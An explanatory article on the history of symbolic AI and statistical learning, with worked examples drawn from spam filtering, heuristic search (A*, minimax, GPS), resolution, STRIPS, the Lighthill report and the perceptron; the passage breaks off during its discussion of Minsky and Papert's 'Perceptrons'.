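# Symbolic AI and statistical learning: the history of the divide, where each works better, and whether to teach them together

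## What symbolic and statistical methods are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or translating a sentence. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken two main approaches. *Symbolic AI* represents knowledge in explicit, readable expressions and reasons over them using logic, rules or search. *Statistical learning* uses data to set a model's numerical parameters. It includes probabilistic models and neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. An AI course at Oregon State University in early 2026 presents the competition between the two approaches as the central theme of the field's history. According to the course, symbolic methods dominated from the 1950s to the late 1980s, and learning began to take over in the mid-1990s.

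Filtering spam (unsolicited bulk email) is a clear example of the difference between symbolic and statistical methods, because it is a small task that programmers tried first with rules and then with statistics.

### One task, done twice

In the symbolic approach, a person reads some spam, notices what gives it away and writes that down as an if-then rule. Microsoft's mail program Outlook 2000 came with 58 such rules. One matches any message whose body contains ",000", "!!" and a dollar sign. Anybody can read that rule, guess its author's reasoning and work out why it caught a given message. The rule also needs no training examples, so it works from the first day.

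It doesn't work all that well, though. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) ran the Outlook patterns over 1,099 messages from one researcher's mailbox, 481 of them spam and 618 legitimate. The patterns caught 255 spam messages, so recall, the share of all spam that was caught, was only 53.01%. They also blocked 13 legitimate messages, so precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, was 95.15%. These results are for patterns modified to ignore capitalization. The original, case-sensitive patterns caught just 189 spam messages and blocked 9 legitimate ones.

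The programmer Paul Graham ran into the same trade-off. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages marked as spam). He spent about six months writing code to detect individual features of spam, but found that the last few percent were very hard to recognise and that stricter filters blocked more good mail.

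Then he tried statistics. He took two piles of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of ordinary mail. Labelled examples like these are training data, and *training* means setting the numbers in a model from them. In Graham's filter, training is mostly counting. For each word the program compares how often it turns up per spam message with how often it turns up per legitimate one, and converts the result into a probability that a message with that word in it is spam. "Sexy" gets .99, "sex" gets .97 and "perl", the name of a programming language that Graham's friends write about, gets .01. (He counts every legitimate occurrence twice, to tilt the filter towards letting mail through.)

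When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from .5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, treating each word as a separate piece of evidence. The rule multiplies probabilities, which makes it look more complicated than it is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each word's probability *p* into a *weight*, a number that fixes how much the word counts:

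weight = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A positive weight pushes the total towards spam and a negative one pushes it towards legitimate mail. A total of zero means even odds. Graham's cut-off, a spam probability of .9, corresponds to a total of 2.20. These are the weights for an unusual, borderline spam from his essay:

| Word | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | .99 each | +4.60 each |
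| enter | .908 | +2.28 |
| quality | .892 | +2.11 |
| investment | .857 | +1.79 |
| valuable | .823 | +1.54 |
| very | .148 | −1.75 |
| organization | .125 | −1.95 |
| supported, people's | .090 each | −2.31 each |
| sorry | .082 | −2.41 |
| standardization | .073 | −2.53 |
| shortest, mandatory | .047 each | −3.00 each |

Before rounding, the positive weights add up to 21.51 and the negative ones to −19.28. The total is 2.23, which corresponds to a probability of just over .90, barely enough to send the message to the spam folder.

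Graham reports that on his own mail this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives, but he gives no matching figures for his finished set of rules. The experiment by Androutsopoulos and colleagues is a fairer comparison because both methods were tested on the same mailbox. They trained a Naive Bayesian classifier, which weighs words in much the same way, on nine tenths of the messages and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times with a different tenth each time. They judged it far superior to the Outlook patterns. The trained filter still had an advantage, because it had learned from this one person's mail, while Microsoft had to write its patterns for everybody.

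Training does not guarantee a good filter either. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham mentions a trained filter from 1998 that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. His one-word "click" rule had about the same false positive rate, though the two were tested on different mail.

### What breaks each filter, and what the repair takes

A rule stops matching when a sender disguises the word it looks for, for example by typing a zero in place of the letter "o". Somebody has to notice, write another rule and check that it doesn't block good mail. With the trained filter, the user presses a "delete as spam" button, and the program adds the message to its spam collection and counts the words again. Graham points out that the misspelt word then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correctly spelt one, since innocent mail hardly ever contains it.

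The trained filter also makes mistakes. One spam got through to Graham because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris" (a friend's name), each of which has a weight of −4.60. "Guarantee", "cgi" and "prices" together add only 10 toward spam, and the fifteen weights sum to about −35, so the filter calculated that the message had almost no chance of being spam. The error comes partly from treating words as independent evidence. Words about programming tend to appear together, but the sum counts each of them in full.

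More examples would help, since the sender's name would soon become a spam word. Graham also suggests counting pairs of words. "Offers" alone has a spam probability of .96, but he expects "special offers" to come out at .99 and "approach offers" at .1 or less. Unlike adding examples, counting pairs requires a person to decide what the program should count, which is design work, much like writing rules.

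Some requirements are easier to write down than to learn. For example, a rule that delivers any message whose sender is in the address book ensures that mail from regular correspondents always arrives. Androutsopoulos and colleagues assumed that such a rule would run before their trained filter, and imitated it by keeping only the first five messages from each sender. A person must also decide how bad it is to lose a good message, because word counts can't determine that. If losing one is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through, the filter should block a message only when its probability of being spam is above .999. If it is as bad as letting nine through, the threshold should be .9.

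Graham's weighted sum is also similar to the basic part of a *neural network*, a model made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths, again called weights, are learned from examples. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Counting is no longer enough to set the weights, so training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

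The weights in a network with many layers are harder to interpret than those in a single sum. In Graham's filter, each weight belongs to a word, so he could look through them and discover that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Most weights inside a deep network have no such label.

### Three questions that the divide runs together

A table in the Oregon State University course lists rules and logic, manual knowledge and explicit reasoning under symbolic AI, and weights, learning and large amounts of data under connectionist AI, the course's term for the other camp. The Outlook patterns fit in the symbolic column and a deep neural network fits in the connectionist one. Many methods fit neither column, because each combines answers to three separate questions: whether the system represents knowledge in symbols or in vectors (lists of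 numbers), whether that knowledge comes from people or data, and whether the system reaches an answer by deduction and search or by numerical calculation.

| Method | Representation | Source of the knowledge | Route to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook's patterns | readable rules | people | matching rules |
| Graham's filter | one number per word | labelled mail | adding weights |
| Decision tree | readable yes/no tests | usually data | following branches |
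| Bayesian network | named variables with probabilities | people, data or both | calculating probabilities |
| Nearest-neighbour filter | stored messages as vectors | labelled mail | measuring distances |
| Samuel's checkers program | weights on named features | features from people, weights from master games | search plus a weighted sum |
| Deep neural network | mostly unlabelled weights | data | numerical calculation |

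A decision tree combines symbolic and statistical methods: it has the form of if-then rules, but a program learns those rules from data. A tree for detecting spam might first test whether a message contains "click", then, if so, whether it also contains "perl", and continue until it reaches a classification. The program chooses these tests from labelled messages, typically by picking the word at each step that best predicts the label. Bayesian networks are the opposite sort of mixture. They consist of named variables, the dependencies between them, and probabilities, so a reader can inspect them, but their answers are calculated arithmetically.

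The nearest-neighbour filter is hard to classify for a different reason: it learns from data, but its training sets almost no parameters. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues tested one that stores every past message and gives each new message the majority label among the stored messages most like it. On 2,893 messages, it did about as well on average as a Naive Bayesian filter, and both clearly beat Outlook's patterns.

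Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the early decades of AI, also combined symbolic and statistical methods. It searched ahead through possible moves and scored the positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of kings and control of the centre. It learned the weights by replaying master games and adjusting them until it predicted the good moves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used this program to argue for explicit knowledge in a draft book review, *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987). He describes a king that pins two enemy pieces against the edge of the board. The side with that king will eventually outnumber its opponent everywhere else and win. But the win may be 30 moves away, too far for the program to search, and the fact is hard to express as a list of weights.

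McCarthy wanted a program that a person could tell about this trick without knowing how the program worked inside. Otherwise, he wrote, teaching it would resemble "education by brain surgery". His argument is good against Samuel's kind of weighted sum but weaker against numerical representation in general, because anyone can now type the same advice in English to a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, without changing its weights. The model may still play the position badly. Some researchers deliberately combine the two approaches by joining a learned model to an explicit symbolic component, in what they call a neurosymbolic system.

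### GOFAI and the physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the book McCarthy was reviewing, the philosopher John Haugeland coined symbolic AI's best-known nickname, "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. He used it for a research programme whose two essential claims were that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that this capacity amounts to automatic symbol manipulation inside the head. Speaking to Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland called GOFAI the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. It was "old-fashioned" because by the mid-1980s its dominance had begun to wane and younger researchers were moving to neural networks.

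Haugeland thought the programme had failed, and he illustrated one reason with Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 example, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and of both kinds of pen, but it would still have to work out that size matters here, and the number of combinations of facts to try grows very quickly. If the sentence follows "They never found the microfilm," a tiny box in a fountain pen becomes plausible. Haugeland considered the neglect of perception and practical skill an even deeper fault.

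Many writers now use GOFAI to mean symbolic AI as a whole. Boden's *GOFAI* (2014), for example, defines it as a label for classical, symbolic AI. Haugeland meant something narrower. His book expressly set aside expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists, because they made no claim to explain the mind. McCarthy thought it was a mistake to leave out expert systems and neglect mathematical logic, and he also objected to Haugeland's definition. He saw AI as a branch of computer science whose only theory was that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, however human minds work. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, called GOFAI a myth in 2015. The disagreement matters in practice because, if GOFAI failed as a theory of human intelligence, that would not be evidence against a program that uses logic to check a proof or plan a delivery route.

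Haugeland's second claim has a more exact predecessor, the physical symbol system hypothesis. Newell and Simon (1975) set it out in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. According to the hypothesis, such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that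 any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence, on the scale of human action. How much the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as a symbol. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau observed in 1994 that if the bits in a computer's memory qualify, sufficiency is nearly trivial, and a neural network running on a computer would also count as a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and they looked for evidence in the programs that they and others had been writing since the 1950s.

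## The first symbolic programs: search and deduction, 1956–1971

Most of the programs that Newell and Simon had in mind work by search. The programmer describes the problem as a set of *states*, such as the positions in a puzzle, and supplies *operators*, the permitted steps from one state to another. The program then looks for a chain of operators from the starting state to the goal. Trying every chain usually takes far too long, so the programmer adds a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb or numerical estimate for choosing which step to try next. This method is called *heuristic search*.

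### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began the Logic Theorist in 1955. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from five axioms. Its states were logical formulas, and its operators were the book's rules for turning one formula into another.

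Theorem 2.01, for example, is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that if p implies its own negation, then p is false. One of the axioms is (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or". The program replaces p with ¬p in this axiom to get (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. The book defines "a → b" as shorthand for "¬a ∨ b", so the program can rewrite ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

Longer proofs need intermediate results. To prove B, the program looks for a known formula of the form A → B and then tries to prove A instead. Several formulas may fit, and each one creates a new problem with its own candidates, so the attempts branch into a tree.

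The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the published one, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the team wrote up the proof with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish the article.

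History of Information also compares the program to a talented mathematician, which overstates its ability. The theorems are elementary ones from propositional logic, where a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is a theorem. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had programmed such a procedure, and it proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes of computing time. Heuristic search is most useful where no such procedure exists or the known one is too slow.

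### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist worked only on logic. In about 1957 the same team began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the problem-solving method separate from the subject matter. Many of its mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. In its central technique, *means-ends analysis*, the program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them and chooses an operator that reduces it.

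Newell and Simon illustrate the idea with a linear equation. Take 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. The goal is an expression of the form "X = a number", so there are three things wrong with the equation:

- There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15.
- There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting it gives 3X = 12.
- X has an unwanted coefficient of 3. Dividing by it gives X = 4.

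This program never takes a wrong step, because its operators preserve the solution and the differences determine which operator comes next. A program that guessed numbers and tested them might also reach 4, but it could try wrong numbers first.

Often the right operator can't be applied yet, so GPS makes the missing condition a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs of different sizes are stacked on the left-hand peg, and the player must move them to the right-hand peg one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move while the other two are on top of it, so GPS's next goal is to get those two to the middle peg. That requires first moving the smallest disc out of the way, which GPS can do at once. Working back up through these goals produces the seven-move solution.

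GPS was less general than its name suggests. For each new subject, a person still had to write down the states, the operators, the differences that mattered and which operators reduced each difference. For the Tower of Hanoi, the person had to specify that the largest disc matters most, and knowing that is a large part of solving the puzzle.

### A* and the shortest route

Means-ends analysis finds a solution but doesn't promise the cheapest one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave an algorithm that does. They called it A* (pronounced "A star"). For each state n it calculates

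f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The algorithm keeps a list of "open" states that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the one with the smallest f, closes it and calculates f for its neighbours. If it finds a cheaper path to a state it has already reached, it lowers that state's g and, if necessary, reopens it. It stops when the state it takes from the list is the goal.

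Suppose a driver wants to get from Alton to Fordham. The roads are Alton–Barrow (52 km), Alton–Corley (60), Alton–Elmsby (35), Barrow–Fordham (93), Corley–Denby (25) and Denby–Fordham (52). The program sets h to the straight-line distance to Fordham, as in the paper's example of cities and roads. That distance is 100 km from Alton, 65 from Barrow, 67 from Corley, 50 from Denby and 130 from Elmsby.

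| Town explored | New values of g + h = f | Open towns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alton | Barrow 52 + 65 = 117; Corley 60 + 67 = 127; Elmsby 35 + 130 = 165 | Barrow 117, Corley 127, Elmsby 165 |
| Barrow | Fordham 145 + 0 = 145 | Corley 127, Fordham 145, Elmsby 165 |
| Corley | Denby 85 + 50 = 135 | Denby 135, Fordham 145, Elmsby 165 |
| Denby | Fordham 137 + 0 = 137 | Fordham 137, Elmsby 165 |
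| Fordham | goal reached, stop | |

The program finds a 145 km route at its second step but doesn't stop, because a route through Corley could still be as short as 127 km. It returns Alton–Corley–Denby–Fordham, at 137 km. It never explores Elmsby, which is the nearest town to Alton but lies in the wrong direction.

A* guarantees a shortest path if h never exceeds the true remaining distance. (The paper also assumes that every step has at least some fixed positive length.) Some open state on the shortest path then always has an f no greater than that path's length, so the algorithm will take that state before it accepts a longer route to the goal. Straight-line distance meets the condition because no road between two places is shorter than the straight line between them. If the program had estimated 90 km from Corley, where the true distance is 77, Corley's f would have been 150. The program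 would then have taken Fordham at 145 and stopped with the longer route.

Setting h to zero everywhere is also safe, but the search then spreads out in all directions and explores Elmsby first. This is in effect Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 shortest-path algorithm. The problem with leaving out g is that the program always goes to the town nearest Fordham, so it chooses Barrow and arrives by the 145 km route. According to the encyclopedia article *A\* search algorithm*, Nilsson had first proposed a method like this for Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Raphael suggested adding the distance already travelled.

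### Games: minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In a game, an opponent who wants the program to lose makes half of the moves. The *minimax* rule assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores each resulting position, as Samuel's checkers program did with its weighted sum. It then works backwards, taking the highest value at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's.

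Here the program has three possible moves, each with three replies. The scores are from the program's point of view.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 7, 6 | 4 |
| Middle | 2, then two replies not examined | at most 2 |
| Right | 6, 5, 8 | 5 |

The program plays Right, which guarantees a score of 5. Moving Left could lead to a 7, but the opponent would choose the 4.

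The program skipped two positions because Left was worth 4 and the opponent could hold Middle to 2, so the other replies to Middle made no difference. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning at every level. It keeps track of the score each side can already count on, called alpha for the program and beta for the opponent, and abandons any line of play that one side would avoid. It gives the same answer as full minimax.

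The saving depends on examining good moves first. In a game with 35 moves in every position, looking four moves ahead requires scoring 1,500,625 positions, but alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to score only 2,449. The program can therefore search up to about twice as deep for the same effort. Newell and Simon say chess programs began using the technique in about 1958. Some of those programs still examined a million branches to choose a move, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred.

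### Resolution: deduction with a single rule

First-order logic has variables, so it can express a statement about every town or every number without listing them all, which propositional logic can't do. In 1965 J. Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a way of proving theorems in first-order logic with one rule of inference. To prove a statement, a program using resolution adds the statement's denial to the facts it already has and looks for a contradiction.

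For example, suppose that every town on the river floods and that Corley is on the river. To prove that Corley floods, the program starts with three clauses:

1. ¬River(x) ∨ Floods(x): any town x either isn't on the river or floods.
2. River(Corley): Corley is on the river.
3. ¬Floods(Corley): Corley doesn't flood. This is the denial.

If x stands for Corley, clauses 1 and 3 contain the same statement, affirmed in one and denied in the other. Finding such a substitution is called *unification*. The program makes the substitution, cancels the matching pair and keeps what is left, ¬River(Corley). This contradicts clause 2, and cancelling the two leaves nothing, so the denial in clause 3 must be false and Corley floods.

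If a conclusion follows from the axioms, resolution can always find a contradiction, given enough time and memory. If it doesn't follow, the program may run forever. A single rule that could in principle prove anything provable was very attractive, but the rule doesn't determine which clauses to combine. If we add a thousand other riverside towns, an unguided program may first deduce that each of them floods. The "set of support" heuristic avoids this by starting from the denial of the conclusion and working backwards. Newell and Simon report that theorem-proving researchers resisted heuristics that could remove the guarantee of finding a proof, and accepted them only after their programs had repeatedly stalled.

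### STRIPS: describing actions

Planning with logic raises another difficulty. If a robot pushes a box from the store to the office, the box moves, but the walls stay the same colour and the other boxes stay where they were. A purely logical description needs axioms for everything that stays the same, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969.

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson avoided most of it in STRIPS, the planner they wrote for Shakey and published in 1971. They described each action with three lists:

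| Action | Preconditions | Facts to delete | Facts to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(a, b) | at(robot, a) | at(robot, a) | at(robot, b) |
| push(box, a, b) | at(robot, a), at(box, a) | at(robot, a), at(box, a) | at(robot, b), at(box, b) |

Anything not on the lists stays as it was, so the programmer has to think of every effect. If a lamp is standing on the box and the description of "push" doesn't include it, the lamp is still in the store in the program's model after the box is pushed out.

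STRIPS chose its actions by means-ends analysis, as GPS did. Suppose the robot is in the hall, the box is in the store and the goal is at(box, office). The action push(box, store, office) adds that fact, but it requires the robot to be in the store. Being in the store becomes a new goal, and go(hall, store) achieves it. The plan is to go to the store and then push the box to the office. Classical planners, which find a sequence of actions from a described start to a described goal, still take action descriptions of essentially this form.

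### Why small successes did not grow

All of these programs faced what researchers call the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each state has b successors and the solution is d steps away, a blind search has b^d paths to consider.

| Choices at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
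| 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 35 (roughly the average in chess) | 52.5 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10³⁰ |

A search that has ten choices at each step and checks a million paths a second would take less than three hours to go ten steps deep and about three million years to go twenty. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast would get only three steps further in the same time.

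A program's success on a small problem was poor evidence that it would succeed on a large one. Researchers often tested their programs on toy blocks on a table. Three labelled blocks can be arranged in stacks in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in almost 59 million. A program with no better method than trying every arrangement can therefore handle three blocks.

A good heuristic reduces the number of branches at each step, but Newell and Simon were clear that this usually only postpones the combinatorial explosion. Heuristics are also much better in some subjects than in others. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a reliable estimate and easy to compute. Nobody has an equally good measure of how far a half-finished proof is from completion, and when the estimate is poor, A* explores almost as much as a blind search.

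Sometimes a better description of the problem makes search unnecessary. Newell and Simon mention the mutilated checkerboard, which is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. A program that places dominoes one by one has a vast number of arrangements to try. But the missing corners are the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The early programs had to rely on a person to notice such shortcuts. They also usually received their problems as tidy statements, such as "block A is on block B", so they didn't have to find the blocks in a picture.

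### What researchers predicted, and the Lighthill report

In November 1957, before most of this was apparent, Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
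| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Chess programs were still at amateur level in the early 1970s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had by 1967. In 1996 a theorem prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. |
| A computer will write music that critics value | A computer composed the *Illiac Suite* in 1957, but computer music was still a curiosity ten years later. |
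| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This came true in part. Such models became dominant in the study of problem solving and some kinds of memory, but not in psychology as a whole. |

Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the speech annoyed psychologists and mathematicians. One of the mathematicians, Richard Bellman, who invented dynamic programming, wrote a sarcastic reply titled *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. It offers would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions.

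Meanwhile, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI, and the Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published the result as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

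Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machine translation and theorem proving, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain and behaviour. He thought both had some respectable achievements, though far fewer than people had hoped. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect A and C. It also included programs that played games or moved blocks in a simulated world. He found deep discouragement in this category, and he doubted whether AI was a coherent field at all.

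Lighthill attributed the disappointments to one general cause, a failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Theorem provers based on pure logic had run into it, as had attempts to make programs learn to recognise more than a handful of spoken words. The programs that worked contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out a molecule's structure from mass-spectrometer readings. He regarded this dependence on human knowledge as a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

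McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He also argued that the three categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, studying the structure of information and problem solving for its own sake. Representing human knowledge in a program was one of the hardest parts of that study, so he didn't accept that needing such knowledge counted as failure. Lighthill had also claimed that a chess program's know-how lay in how it scored positions. McCarthy answered that experiments had shown that choosing which lines to examine mattered even more.

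McCarthy conceded, however, that AI had been only "moderately successful", and he complained of papers that announced a new feat without explaining how the program had achieved it. He also criticised the inventors of general schemes, such as GPS, for publishing predictions that depended on their scheme being able to handle everything. He himself had bet £250 that a program would play chess at a much higher level by 1978, and he lost.

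The two sides agreed more about the technical problems than their tone suggests. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon also described theorem provers severely limited by the combinatorial explosion, and suspected that expert performance needed very large stores of knowledge. They estimated that a program might need around 50,000 patterns to play master-level chess. Lighthill was weaker as a forecaster. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but this became routine once neural networks could learn it from examples. He also claimed that a path-finding program needs stored human estimates of distance, but on a road map A* can calculate them from coordinates.

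The overview published online with the report says that it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and the funding council in Britain, and that this loss lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until September 1982.

### What passed into ordinary computing

Even Lighthill acknowledged that AI had contributed to programming. The most widely used contribution is *list processing*, which Newell, Shaw and Simon developed in 1956 because the formulas in the Logic Theorist had to grow and change shape while the program ran. Programmers then normally had to decide in advance how much storage each piece of data would take. In a list, each item comes with the address of the next one, so the program can add items wherever there is free memory. An item can also be the address of another list, so lists can be nested to any depth.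 This confused colleagues at first, and they kept asking which list held the actual data.

McCarthy built his programming language LISP on these lists in 1959 and 1960. Later languages adopted its conditional expressions and functions that call themselves. McCarthy also counted time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, among the ideas first proposed with AI in mind. He admitted that none of these was specific to AI and that someone might have invented them without AI research.

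Lists are also a natural way to store algebra. In LISP the expression x² + 3x can be written as `(+ (* x x) (* 3 x))`. To differentiate it, a program applies the rule for sums to the outer list and the rule for products to each inner one, then simplifies the result to 2x + 3. Integration is harder because no simple set of rules covers every case. James Slagle's program SAINT, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1961, used heuristic search and solved 84 of 86 calculus problems. Later programs from MIT, including the algebra system Macsyma, recognised the type of integral and applied the right method directly, with much less search. Their commercial successors, such as Maple and Mathematica, are now standard tools for scientists and engineers. Lighthill praised the algebra programs of his day but treated them as ordinary computing and described AI as the attempt to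 go well beyond them.

Route finding has changed less. Video games use A* and its variants to move characters around obstacles. Navigation services build on the same family of shortest-path algorithms, but to cover a whole continent they also calculate many shortcuts in advance. Without these shortcuts, even a well-guided search would have to examine too many junctions for each request.

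## The perceptron and why neural-network research lost support, 1958–1972

Most early AI programs started with knowledge that a person had written down. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that would learn from examples. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) suggested that the brain might never store copies of what it sees. Instead, experience would change the connections between nerve cells so that a similar sight later set off the same response. He called this the "connectionist" position, and he analysed it with probability theory rather than symbolic logic because nobody knew the brain's exact wiring.

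In the late 1950s, Rosenblatt's team built a perceptron called the Mark I with funding from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the people involved, the machine filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit took signals from up to 40 sensors, wired at random, and fired if their total reached a threshold. Training left these connections fixed and altered only the weights between the association units and the response units. An electric motor turned a dial to set each weight.

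### The learning rule

A response unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. During training, a person supplies the correct output, or target, for each example, and the machine changes each weight by this amount:

change = rate × (target − output) × input

If the output is right, the weights don't change. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the weights of the active inputs go down, and if it fails to fire when it should, they go up. The weights of inactive inputs stay the same.

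Suppose a unit with two inputs, A and B, has to learn logical AND, so it should fire only when both are on. A's weight starts at 4 and B's at 0, the threshold is 2.5 and the rate is 1. (The full rule also adjusts the threshold, as if it were another weight, but keeping it fixed makes the arithmetic shorter.) When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit is always right. These are the totals for the other three cases:

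| Pass | Only B on | Only A on | Both on | Weights of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, right | 4, wrong: A falls to 3 | 3, right | 3 and 0 |
| 2 | 0, right | 3, wrong: A falls to 2 | 2, wrong: A rises to 3, B to 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 1, right | 3, wrong: A falls to 2 | 3, right | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 1, right | 2, right | 3, right | 2 and 1 |

Four corrections are enough here. More generally, Rosenblatt's *perceptron convergence theorem* of 1960 guarantees that if some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will reach such a set from any starting weights after a finite number of corrections, as long as every example keeps coming up.

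The usual proof that the corrections must stop uses two bounds on the length of the weight vector, which starts at zero. Each correction moves the vector at least a fixed distance in the direction of a correct solution, so after k corrections its length is at least proportional to k. But the rule makes corrections only after mistakes, when the change is at a right angle to the vector or points partly against it, so the length can grow no faster than the square root of k. Both bounds can hold only up to some value of k, which limits the number of corrections.

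The theorem doesn't tell us whether a solution exists, how long the training will take or how the machine will do on new examples.

### Why one unit can't compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. A unit that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both off, output 0: 0 < t
- Only A on, output 1: a ≥ t
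- Only B on, output 1: b ≥ t
- Both on, output 0: a + b < t

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b ≥ 2t, but adding the first and last gives a + b < 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so training cannot find a solution.

An intermediate unit solves the problem. A and B each have a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The intermediate unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit's total input is therefore 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, as required.

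Researchers knew the limits of a single layer years before Minsky and Papert's book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive-or and recommended adding more layers. Networks with more layers were difficult to train because the learning rule needs a target for each unit, and the correct final output provides a target for the output unit but not for the intermediate units.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

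In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky, one of the leaders of symbolic AI, and Seymour Papert, a mathematician, both at MIT, studied machines made of association units. Each unit can compute anything from the points it sees, but it sees only part of the picture. The largest number of points that any unit sees is the perceptron's *order*. Without such a limit there would be no theory, since one unit could look at the whole picture and pass on the answer.

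A machine of this kind can easily compute exclusive-or, because one association unit can receive both inputs. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, states that each unit in Rosenblatt's design took input from a single point, but the Mark I had 40 connections per unit.

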